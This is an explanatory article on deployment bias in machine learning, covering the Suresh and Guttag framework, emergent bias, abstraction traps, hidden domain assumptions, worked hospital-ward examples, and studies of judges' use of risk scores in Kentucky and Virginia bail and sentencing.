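# Deployment bias: how unstated assumptions about use fail once a machine learning system is deployed

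## What deployment bias is and where the idea came from

Deployment bias is the harm that arises when people use a machine learning system differently from the way its developers assumed when they designed and tested it. The system may perform exactly as they measured and still do damage, because something they took for granted about its users, its workplace, its purpose or the surrounding society turns out to be false. The term comes from research on fairness in machine learning, but the idea goes back to studies of ordinary software in the 1990s.

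ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* reports a Wisconsin sentencing that shows the pattern. In February 2013 Paul Zilly came before a judge in Barron County for stealing a lawnmower and a few tools. The prosecution asked for one year in the local jail, followed by supervision, and the defense accepted a plea deal. But the judge had seen Zilly's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes, and they put him at high risk of violence. The judge threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Later that year Tim Brennan, who created the program, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a ruling on another man's appeal,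 called such tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, though it let judges keep consulting them within limits. The objection holds even if the score is accurate, because a perfect forecast of reoffending would not establish how much punishment the theft of a lawnmower deserves.

### The life of a model

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from examples. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system from its first data to its release, which makes it useful for learning the vocabulary.

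To build a model, a team first picks a target population, such as everyone in one state who has applied for a loan, and collects data on part of it, called the development sample. For each person, the team records features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, in this case whether the person paid back an earlier loan. If the sample has 1,000 people, the team might train the model on 600, use 100 to compare versions, and hold back 300 for a final test.

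Training means adjusting the model until its predictions about repayment match the labels as closely as possible. The team trains several kinds of model and keeps the one that does best on the 100 people. It then evaluates that model by running it on the 300 people whose data it has not yet used and counting the mistakes. The team has to decide which mistakes matter, since lenders worry about approving people who default and applicants worry about undeserved refusals. It may also test the model on a benchmark, a public dataset that many developers use to compare their work.

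The model outputs a number between 0 and 1. Before release, someone has to turn it into something a bank employee can read, perhaps "low risk", "unsure" and "high risk", or a recommendation to lend or not. Someone also has to design the screen and give applicants a way to contest the result. Once released, the system scores its use population, the people who actually apply. They may not resemble the development sample.

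The 300 test cases contain no information about how people will use the model's output once loan officers have it. An officer with a queue of customers may treat "unsure" as a no, because a refusal rarely gets her into trouble. Her branch may send every "high risk" case to a manager who approves anyone with a long-standing account. A year later, another department may start using the scores to set interest rates.

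### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework out of impatience with the phrase "biased data", which people apply to almost any failure. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women, retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague has a model that underrates women who apply for jobs as laboratory technicians. He adds more women too, and nothing changes, because his trouble lies in the human ratings that he used as labels. Different sources of harm need different repairs, so the framework gives each its own name:

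- Historical bias: the data describe the world correctly, but the world they describe leads the model to harmful results. Software that learns from large bodies of text picks up the association between "nurse" and women.
- Representation bias: the development sample has too few of some of the people or things the model will meet. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China.
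- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what it should measure, as when arrests stand in for crime.
- Aggregation bias: a single model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. A phrase that sounds like a threat in one tweet may be a local rapper's lyric in another.
- Learning bias: a choice in training widens the gaps in performance. Shrinking a model to save space can cost the most accuracy on rare cases.
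- Evaluation bias: the test data or the metrics give a misleading picture of quality. Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of one common face benchmark, so testing on it did not expose how badly commercial products did on them.
- Deployment bias: the problem that a model's developers meant it to solve does not match the way people actually use it.

The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, and one system can have several of these biases at once. They use COMPAS as an example of both measurement bias and the general problem of risk scores in practice.

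An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), listed six sources of bias, not including learning bias, and attributed deployment bias to "inappropriate" use or interpretation. That word implies that the user is at fault. The 2021 definition instead describes a mismatch, and a developer who never found out how a bank branch works is partly responsible for it.

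According to Suresh and Guttag, the mismatch often arises because developers build and test a system as if it ran by itself, when people and institutions decide how its output is used. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, cites the same definition but stresses the opposite mismatch, in which a system designed to assist people is used autonomously. The designers expected a person to check the output, but nobody does. Testing the model alone would not reveal either form of deployment bias.

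The idea has spread beyond the paper that named it. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warned in 2022 that developers often test AI systems in idealized scenarios and that a system's original purpose can drift once people put it to new uses. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls much the same thing "use-case bias" and points out that a technically accurate model can become unsafe out of context. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues the claim in its title for current AI models. It adds that the monitoring companies already do isn't enough, because clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets the company's goals but not, for example, whether it helps users check its answers.

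### The decision function

Suresh and Guttag also express their framework mathematically, which shows where deployment bias occurs. They start with what a developer would ideally know about people, such as their creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. A sampling step selects people from the target population. A measuring step replaces the ideal quantities with recorded ones, such as a credit score. The computer learns the model, a function *f*, from these records. An evaluation function then compares the output of *f* with the recorded outcomes in the test data and returns a grade.

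After release a new case *x* arrives, and the model returns *f(x)*. Somebody or something still has to decide. Suresh and Guttag call this last step *h*, the decision function. It combines the model's output with outside information *z* to give the real-world decision *d*:

*d = h(f(x), z)*

In the loan example, *x* is the application and *f(x)* might be an estimated 30% chance of default. The outside information *z* is anything else that bears on the case, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, a monthly lending target or the officer's impression of the applicant. The decision *d* is whether to grant the loan, and *h* is the officer together with the bank's rules. In other settings, *h* is a judge, a nurse or some simple office software. Deployment bias arises when *h* behaves in ways the designers did not expect and so changes *d*.

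The grade from the evaluation depends only on *f* and the test data, not on *h* or *z*. Anyone who uses that grade to predict good decisions is therefore assuming something about *h*, usually without stating it. The simplest assumption is a fixed cut-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes this as the most basic form of decision rule, in which the decision is 1 if the prediction exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. Under such a rule, *z* has no effect and the predictions determine every decision once the threshold is set, but loan officers do not decide by a fixed threshold.

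Zilly's case fits the formula. Wisconsin introduced COMPAS in its prisons and probation offices to support decisions about placement, supervision and treatment. The court used the same *f(x)* in a different *h*, whose output was a prison term.

The formula also explains why developers find deployment bias hard to repair. They control *f*, but courts, hospitals and banks control *h*, and Suresh and Guttag concede that this makes the problem challenging. They suggest models that people can interpret and screens that show how uncertain a prediction is, but these can influence *h* only indirectly. One *f* may also have many decision functions. A company that sells its loan model to fifty banks has one set of test results but fifty versions of *h*, some of which may work well while others do harm.

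The formula is still too simple to describe real use. It follows a single case from *x* to *d*, but decisions also affect future applicants and future data, as Suresh and Guttag's own diagram of the process shows. It also treats *h* as fixed, although people change their habits as they get used to a tool.

### Emergent bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had described most of this in 1996, when few of the systems in question learned from data. *Bias in Computer Systems* examined 17 systems from fields such as banking, education, medicine and law, and sorted the biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, habits and attitudes that existed before the system, and is usually introduced unintentionally. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, or from reducing human qualities to numbers. Emergent bias appears only when people use the system in a particular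 context, typically some time after the design is finished.

Emergent bias takes two forms. In the first, society's knowledge or values change after a system is designed, and the design does not reflect the change. One of the 17 systems, the program that matches American medical graduates with hospitals, had a problem of this general kind as married couples became more common among the graduates. In the second, the system's users differ in knowledge or values from the people the designers had in mind.

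Friedman and Nissenbaum's example of a gap in knowledge is a cash machine that a bank installs in a neighborhood where most people cannot read. The screen gives written instructions for inserting the card. Every component works, and a trial with the bank's own staff would find no fault, because the staff can read. The design depends on the hidden assumption that customers can read too. A hidden assumption is something that must be true of the context of use for the system to do its job, but that nobody stated or tested. Their example of a gap in values is mathematics software in the form of a competitive game, which a school gives to pupils whose culture prizes cooperation. These hypothetical examples show how emergent bias can arise, but neither they nor a set of 17 systems could show how common it is.

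Emergent bias is the closest precursor of deployment bias, but "bias" does not mean quite the same thing in the two terms. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favor of others. This excludes random errors and unequal results that have a fair reason. Suresh and Guttag use "bias" to mean a source of harm. They admit that the word is overloaded and use it mainly because earlier writers did. Deployment bias in their sense need not affect some groups more than others. If loan officers misread a confusing screen and turn away good applicants of every kind at the same rate, that is deployment bias, but Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it bias. A case from India meets both definitions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes fingerprint checks that engineers designed in controlled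 conditions and officials then introduced at shops that hand out food rations. Many of the customers were manual laborers with worn fingerprints, so the failures fell on them.

The 1996 scheme had successors before Suresh and Guttag. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, cite a list of biases that Danks and London drew up in 2017 for autonomous systems. It includes "transfer context bias", which comes from using an algorithm outside the setting it was made for, and "interpretation bias", which comes from misreading its output. Both would now count as deployment bias. Simon and colleagues also report the criticism that research on fairness in machine learning had concentrated on preexisting bias, which reaches a model through its data, and had neglected technical and emergent bias. One likely reason is that researchers can download a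 dataset and correct it at their desks, but to study emergent bias they have to visit the branch, ward or courtroom where the system is used.

### The abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer a deeper explanation of the neglect. Computer scientists learn early to practice abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Abstraction makes software possible, but they argue that fairness is a property of social settings such as courts and workplaces, so it can't be found by examining the software alone. They name five traps that follow from this habit. Two concern the aims of a project. The formalism trap is assuming that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness, and the solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer may involve no technology.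 The other three, the framing, portability and ripple-effect traps, directly concern what happens after release.

A designer falls into the framing trap by modeling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suresh and Guttag cite this trap in their definition of deployment bias, and it amounts to leaving out *h*. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with software that is guaranteed to keep the difference in treatment between two racial groups within a stated limit if its users apply certain cut-offs. Suppose a loan model recommends approval for 60% of one group and 57% of another, within a promised limit of five points. Loan officers accept every approval but overturn a quarter of the refusals in the first group, perhaps because they know those families, and none in the second. This raises approvals in the first group to 70% and widens the gap to 13 points. The guarantee still holds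 for the model's recommendations, but not for the officers' final decisions.

As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose drawing the boundary of the system around people as well as code. They admit that nobody can design for every social contingency, so they ask for at least one technical and one social element inside the boundary. Their paper argues from concepts and case studies and does not test the proposal, so it is unclear how much it would help.

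Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a solution from one social setting to another. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this preference because the same method can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Statisticians have techniques for adapting a model to a new setting, but Selbst and colleagues argue that these techniques treat a change of context as a change in the pattern of features and labels, which doesn't adequately describe how one court differs from another.

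Their illustration comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The engineers had considered differences in electrical sockets but not how a village might share a generator or how people would meter and pay for the electricity, and the equipment failed. Akrich calls the expectations that designers build into an object a "script", and a script works only where the people and things it assumes are present. Selbst and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a system that takes full account of one social setting is no longer portable to another. That would be expensive for a company that hopes to sell one product everywhere.

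The ripple-effect trap is the failure to see that a new tool changes the setting it enters. It adds a possibility the formula leaves out, that *h* can change. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion, and they may treat the hundredth score differently from the first. People may also fight over the tool as part of an older conflict. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who would run the machines and interpret the results. A tool can also change people's goals. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven accepted reasons for punishing offenders, and a score that quantifies one of them, preventing further crime by locking people up, may draw attention away from the others.

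The inputs can also change, because people react to being measured. The COMPAS questionnaire asks, for example, how many of a person's friends have been arrested, and people can easily guess which answer helps them. Selbst and colleagues present such gaming as plausible but did not observe it. If enough people distort their answers, a model that learned from honest ones will produce wrong scores, even though its code hasn't changed.

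## How deployment bias differs from biased data, biased evaluation and distribution shift

If people learn to give flattering answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, the model's inputs change even though the model stays the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. It can also be called deployment bias, because people shade their answers only once judges use the scores. Both labels are correct, but the one a team chooses guides what it does next, and the wrong choice can lead it to spend a year collecting data that will not help.

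### Where each fault lies

Suresh and Guttag's notation makes it possible to match each fault to a step. Besides the model *f* and the decision function *h*, it uses *s* for sampling, *r* and *t* for measuring features and labels, and *k* for computing the grade from the test data.

Biased data come from *s*, *r* or *t*. Suresh and Guttag imagine a model of an infectious disease that should work for all adults, but the data cover only people who seemed ill enough for further screening. The fault is in *s*, and records of milder cases would help. They also imagine a company that judges the quality of factory work by counting errors, but watches one site more closely than the rest. Workers at that site will look worse even if they are not. The company has to change how it measures quality, because its supervisors would produce the same uneven counts in any new records.

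Evaluation bias lies in *k* or in the test data. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) points out that if nine cases in ten belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class will be 90% accurate. A better metric or a more representative test set corrects the evaluation but doesn't change the model's predictions, so someone still has to improve the model or decide not to release it.

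Faults in the data and in the evaluation often occur together, because teams usually take their test cases from the same collection as their training cases. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe a breast cancer imaging project in which a misaligned beam-shaping part in the X-ray machine left bright pixels near the edges of some images, all from patients with cancer. These pixels raised the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The researchers found the cause only because the results looked too good and they went back to the images. Testing on other images from the same collection would also have inflated the score of a model that relied on those pixels.

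In distribution shift, the mix of inputs *x* may change, as when a hospital starts to admit younger patients, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes *y* may change, as when a recession makes borrowers with good records default. Suresh and Guttag do not give distribution shift a separate category. They count it as representation bias when a developer uses Boston data for Indianapolis, or 30-year-old Boston data for Boston today. The usual fix is to retrain the model on recent data from the place where it is used.

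Deployment bias arises in *h*, so decisions can be bad even when the sample is representative, the measurements and the evaluation are sound, and the population has not changed. The training data contain features and outcomes but no record of how a nurse or a loan officer responds to a prediction. Adding more of the same data can therefore improve *f* but does not change *h*.

### Two wards

In a hypothetical example, North Hospital uses a model to flag patients who have a dangerous infection. Wards A and B each have 50 ill patients, and staff treat only those whom the model flags. The model flags 40 of the ill patients in each ward, or 80%. Staff in ward A act on 90% of these flags and treat 36 patients, or 72% of the ill patients. Ward B is short of nurses, and its staff act on 30% of the flags and treat 12 patients, or 24%.

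An auditor who compares the model's flags with the patients' true condition will find no gap between the wards, because the gap in treatment comes entirely from *h*.

South Hospital gets the same results for a different reason. Its staff act on every flag, but its model flags 72% of the ill patients in ward A and only 24% in ward B.

| | Ill patients | Ill patients flagged | Flags acted on | Ill patients treated |
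|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, ward A | 50 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| North, ward B | 50 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| South, ward A | 50 | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| South, ward B | 50 | 12 | 100% | 12 |

The two hospitals look identical in their treatment records, and North looks fair if only the model is audited. An evaluator needs logs of both predictions and actions, matched patient by patient, to tell whether patients at each hospital miss treatment because of the model's predictions or because of how staff act on them.

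The hospitals need different fixes. South could collect more records from ward B and retrain the model. If this raised its sensitivity there (the share of ill patients it flags) from 24% to 72%, ward B would treat 36 patients, as many as ward A.

Suppose North does the same and collects so much data that its model becomes perfect, flagging all 50 ill patients in each ward. If the staff act on the same share of flags as before, ward A now treats 45 patients and ward B treats 15. Ward B treats three more patients than before, but the gap between the wards widens from 24 patients to 30. The share of ill patients treated is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that staff act on, so while ward B's staff act on 30% of flags, the ward cannot treat more than 30% of its ill patients, however good the model is. If they acted on 90% of flags, the ward would treat 36 patients instead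 of 12, even with the old model.

The logs would help North by providing a different kind of data. They would show that staff in ward B passed over 28 of 40 correct flags, but not why. The nurses may have been busy, or the flags may have arrived during a change of shift. Passing over some of the 28 may even have been the right decision, if a doctor judged that a frail patient would not survive the treatment. Someone would have to go to the ward and ask the staff to find out.

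### What exactly a hidden assumption is

North's managers believed that a model that finds 80% of the ill would get most of them treated. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve, has precise terms for what they overlooked. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine from its environment and defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification contains what a programmer needs to build the machine without knowing anything more about the world. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, goes further and says that the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

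Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the framework to machine learning. Its central relation is

*D, S ⊨ R*

Here *D* stands for the domain assumptions, which describe the environment, *S* for the system's behavior, and *R* for the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means that *R* holds in every situation where *D* and *S* both hold. One of their examples is a car that brakes at pedestrian crossings. The requirement is that people can cross safely, and the system's part is to detect the crossing and brake. Meeting the requirement also depends on the domain assumption that the crossing is visible. In thick fog that assumption fails, and the car can hit someone even if its software meets its specification.

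For the wards, let *R* be the statement that at least 70% of the ill patients in each ward receive treatment, and let *S* be the statement that the model flags 80% of them. *S* and *D* together imply *R* only if *D* includes the assumption that staff act on at least 87.5% of the flags for ill patients, since 70% divided by 80% is 87.5%. Staff in ward A act on 90% of these flags, but staff in ward B act on less than 87.5%, so *R* fails in ward B although *S* is true. At South Hospital, staff act on every flag, so *D* is true, but *S* is false in ward B.

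A hidden assumption is a part of *D* that the guarantee needs but nobody stated or tested. The guarantee needs a part of *D* if *R* no longer follows without it. The example also included the assumption that staff treat nobody without a flag, but *R* does not depend on this, because the hospital would only do better if doctors found and treated some ill patients on their own.

When an assumption in *D* is false, *R* is no longer guaranteed but may still hold by luck. In a third ward, the staff might ignore half the flags while an experienced doctor catches most of the missed patients on her rounds. The hospital would see good results, conclude that the system works, and discover the false assumption only when she retired.

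The relation alone does not separate deployment bias from distribution shift, because both can make *D* false. Bennaceur and colleagues observe that what a learned system does depends implicitly on assumptions about its training data and its surroundings. For example, "the model flags 80% of the ill" is true only of patients like those in the test. For a machine learning system, it therefore helps to divide the assumptions in *D* into two groups. Distribution shift makes assumptions about the cases that reach the model false. Deployment bias results when assumptions about what the system is for and what people do with its output are false.

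Bennaceur and colleagues describe a method of searching for such failures in simulation and three kinds of repair. Engineers can change *S*, for example by having the software page a doctor when a flag goes unanswered for an hour. The hospital can revise *R* to set a lower target. Or the developer can spell out *D* and limit the system to the conditions in which the guarantee holds, such as wards with enough nurses. With deployment bias, it is often also possible to make *D* true, for example by hiring more nurses, which can't be done when *D* concerns something like fog.

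### Rival definitions

Some writers follow Suresh and Guttag's older wording and define deployment bias as inappropriate use rather than as a mismatch. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) repeats that wording and places the problem in the data-analysis phase, where people interpret results. It recommends testing the model in its real setting and training the users. Testing would help North Hospital, but training probably would not. The nurses in ward B already understand the flags and use them for their intended purpose. They don't have time to answer them, so a definition based on inappropriate use would not cover their ward.

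*The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) attributes the problem to human review. It gives the example of an insurance company whose investigators review every claim that a model marks as fraudulent, and who may unconsciously bring their own prejudices to the review. This is a case of deployment bias, and it is awkward because companies often add human review as a safeguard. But prejudice is only one way for *h* to go wrong, since an unprejudiced investigator with ten minutes per claim may accept whatever the model suggests.

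Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski count use for a purpose other than the original one as deployment bias, which fits the mismatch definition well. They also mention quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. A quantized model may give different results from the original, but a team could detect this by running the old test set on it. Quantization happens around the time of release, but it is a change in *f*. The mismatch definition does not depend on timing, so quantization counts as deployment bias only if the term covers everything that goes wrong at the deployment stage.

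In his 2025 thesis Baumann gives the idea a mathematical form, as a bias on the decision. With his symbols adapted to the ones used here, the equation is

*d = h(ŷ) − βA*

where *ŷ* is the model's prediction, *A* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and *β* is the size of the bias. A companion equation for what he calls algorithmic bias subtracts a similar term from the prediction instead: *ŷ = f(x) − βA*. The pair matches the two hospitals. Let *A* be 1 for patients in ward B, and read the equations as averages over the ill. At North, *β* is 48 percentage points on the decision, the difference between 72% and 24%. At South, the same 48 points come off the prediction.

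The equation is convenient for generating artificial data, and Baumann proposes it for that purpose, although his experiments concern biased data and do not use it. It is too narrow as a definition because it captures harm only when one group suffers more than another. If both of North's wards acted on only 30% of flags, *β* would be zero, yet 38 of the 50 ill patients in each ward would go untreated. The equation also reduces everything that happens in a ward to a single number, and Baumann concedes that it is difficult to model all the ways people act on predictions.

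*The Gold in Bias*, from September 2026, instead uses narrower categories, including "use-case bias", "interface-induced bias" for misleading screens and "thresholding bias" for badly chosen cut-offs. These names are more specific than "deployment bias", so a designer who hears "interface-induced" knows to look at the screen. But the paper also lists "biased data" as the technical factor behind use-case bias, which invites the mistake that the wards illustrate, because a dataset can accurately represent the setting it came from and still be wrong for a new one.

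### Cases that fit more than one category

The main example of use-case bias in *The Gold in Bias* shows how hard it can be to separate deployment bias from distribution shift. A company trains a model to detect toxic comments in public forums, and someone later installs it in a private messaging app, where it flags sarcasm and slang between friends. The messages differ from the forum comments, so this is distribution shift, and the company could collect private messages, label them and retrain. The purpose has also changed, because a forum removes insults partly to protect other readers, and a private conversation has none. Whatever harm remains after retraining is deployment bias. For example, a retrained filter might recognize insults in private messages perfectly and still delete messages that neither person wanted removed.

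A metric that does not suit the actual use is harder to classify. The audit at North Hospital measured only sensitivity, which does not count false alarms. Suppose the model also flags 10 healthy patients in ward A and 160 in ward B. In ward A, 40 of 50 flags are correct, or 80%. In ward B, 40 of 200 are correct, or 20%, so it is reasonable for nurses there to pass over most flags. The auditors' choice of metric is evaluation bias, but they made it because of a hidden assumption about *h*, that nurses would answer every flag however often the flags were wrong.

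Both labels apply here, and each explains part of the failure. A better metric would have revealed the problem before release, but patients in ward B would benefit only once someone acted on it. The case is also an exception to the rule that more data cannot repair *h*. If the nurses ignore flags because most are false, a better model may change their behavior. Retraining helps when people are responding to the model's faults, but not when they are short of time.

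No metric is right for every use. Suresh and Guttag give the example of software that predicts crime, where the police may care most about not missing dangerous people, while residents may care most about not being wrongly labeled as dangerous. Evaluators can't choose between these priorities from the test data, because the choice depends on what the police will do to the people the software flags. Wrongly flagging someone does far less harm if it leads to an offer of help than if it leads to a search.

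Faults in *h* can also cause faults in the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that lenders learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan, so each decision affects which cases are available for the next round of training and possibly testing. According to Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, something similar happens in medicine when clinicians rely too heavily on software and their decisions become the records for new models.

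North Hospital could create biased data itself if it confirmed the infection only in patients it treats and recorded everyone else as healthy. Its new data would then contain 36 ill patients from ward A and 12 from ward B, although each ward had 50. A model trained on these records would estimate that the infection is three times as common in ward A, and collecting more such records would make this error look better supported. The next audit would also be misleading. Since staff treat only flagged patients, the model would have flagged every patient recorded as ill, and its measured sensitivity would be 100% in both wards. The shortage of nurses would thus have led to measurement bias and evaluation bias as well.

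### Is the category too broad?

A skeptic could object that "deployment bias" explains very little if it covers a shortage of nurses, a prejudiced investigator and a misplaced chat filter, and that it could become as much of a catch-all as "biased data". Most of the other categories that Suresh and Guttag list concern a step that an engineer can adjust, such as the sampling or the metric, whereas deployment bias concerns *h*, which may be an entire hospital.

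The best defence of deployment bias as a category is that it identifies where a failure occurs, which is useful even when the cause is unknown. Once North Hospital knows that flagged patients are going untreated, it can stop collecting training data and start logging what staff do after a flag. This defence works only if the category has limits, so failures caused by compressing a model or by a simple change in the patients should be excluded.

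To choose a repair, the hospital needs to know which assumption failed, as well as where the failure arose. A manager can check "staff act on at least 87.5% of flags" against last month's logs and use it to plan the rota. The manager can't do either with the label "deployment bias" alone, which is little more informative than "biased data". It is also unclear how reliably people can apply the categories. Suresh and Guttag support theirs with examples but do not test whether two teams would give the same failure the same label.

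A related worry is that developers will use the term to shift blame to the customer, since a problem in *h* sounds like the customer's. The relation *D, S ⊨ R* makes that harder. A company that sells software to a hospital "to get more patients treated" has promised *R*, not just *S*, and that promise depends on *D* whether or not anyone wrote *D* down. If the company never asked how many nurses ward B had, it is partly responsible for the failure.

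## Wrong assumptions about the people who act on a system's output

A company that sells a risk score to a court or a hospital usually assumes that a professional will read the score as intended and combine it sensibly with whatever else she knows. Tests of the model provide no evidence for this, because the professional is part of *h*. She may ignore the score, follow it without thinking, cite it only when it suits her, or interpret the same score differently for different people.

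The most developed evidence comes from criminal courts, where researchers can check fairly easily whether a defendant missed a hearing or got into trouble again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research and divide what influences a judge into three parts. *X* is the recorded information that the tool also uses, such as age and criminal history. *U* is relevant information that the tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, which includes the defendant's demeanor and the judge's own tiredness. The outside information *z* in the decision function therefore mixes *U* and *ε*, and the developer assumes that judges can tell them apart.

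Judges have aims besides prediction, such as making a punishment fit the crime. A judge may depart from a score because she knows something useful, because she is reacting to noise, or because she wants something the score does not measure, and the departure looks the same in the court's records whatever the reason.

### Kentucky's bail reform

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. The state's jails and prisons filled up between 2000 and 2010, and the cost strained its budget. Courts already had a tool for predicting which defendants would miss court or face a new arrest, but judges used it inconsistently. In 2011 the legislature made it a mandatory part of the bail decision. The law also made immediate release without a secured financial bond the default for every defendant the tool rated low or moderate risk.

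Judges kept the final say and could easily override the default. A court officer would telephone the judge, describe the case and give the risk level, and the judge would decide within a few minutes. To require money bail, the judge only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The actual rise was four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years the rate had fallen below its level before the reform. Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and concluded that judges had returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose with the extra releases, although supporters of such tools had promised large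 cuts in incarceration with no harm to public safety. After accounting for different trends across regions, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention, which critics had warned would widen.

The reform changed the terms of bail much more than it changed who was released. Before the reform, judges waived money bail in only about a third of cases, yet 63% of defendants got out, so roughly half of those released had probably paid. Waiving bail money for someone who would have paid anyway saves them the expense but does not increase the number released. The state's plan therefore depended on two assumptions, that judges would comply and that the defendants who benefited would otherwise have stayed in jail.

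Judges varied widely in how often they followed the default, which was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money. The median judge did so for 37% of these defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70%, and others almost never did. A defendant's chances depended heavily on which judge handled the case, even though the model and the law were the same across Kentucky.

Stevenson's design compares periods before and after the law, so other changes around 2011 could have affected the results. It also cannot separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of being told what to do with it, since the law dealt with both.

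### The same scores with a new recommendation

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated these effects with a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher determine which cases receive a treatment. Kentucky calculated its scores the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, rating cases with 0 to 5 points low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear these levels throughout this period. Once the law took effect in June 2011, cases scoring below 14 also came with a recommendation not to require money, while high-risk cases came with no recommendation.

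Albright compared about 131,000 initial bail decisions and found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%. The prediction was already available, so a recommendation that only passed it on should have changed nothing.

Albright also compared only defendants near the cut-off, where scores of 13 and 14 mean almost the same risk. Before the law, falling just below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.1 percentage points, because judges were told the risk was "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these defendants had earlier felony convictions. After the law, it raised the chance by 13.7 points. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself accounts for the difference of 7.6 points. This effect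 is large for such borderline cases, since only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release reduces the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime if released, and rates the blame she would face at 10. The expected blame from release is 2. She rates the drawback of requiring money bail at 1.5 on the same scale, because jail is expensive. Since 1.5 is less than 2, she requires bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. She can point to the law if something goes wrong, so the blame she would face falls to 5 and the expected blame falls to 1. She now waives bail, even though her opinion of the defendant has not changed. The data fit this explanation, but they do not show what judges were thinking.

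The main weakness of the experiment is that some judges may not have asked for the risk level before the law made them consider it, in which case the law gave them a new prediction as well as a new recommendation. Albright tested for this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label made a 6.7-point difference there before the law and an 8.3-point difference after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the estimate at the upper cut-off from 7.6 points to 6.2. The period before the law is also less than three months long, because the state had changed its scoring method that March.

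These results are consistent with Stevenson's. Albright measured the terms of bail over two years, while Stevenson also measured who was released and tracked the effect as it faded.

The choice of cut-off also matters. About 90% of Kentucky's cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been waiving money bail in only a third of cases. The legislature could have used the same predictions to match what judges were already doing, but it would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

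Among defendants with identical scores, the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offenses. The state wanted to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders and divert them from prison or jail, for example to probation. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance by judges could have raised the diversion rate by up to 25%. Instead, the rate fell from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

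Virginia's judges used the risk score in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges became more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones, and the two changes canceled out. These changes should have reduced crime if the score had helped judges lock up the right people, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that they did. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

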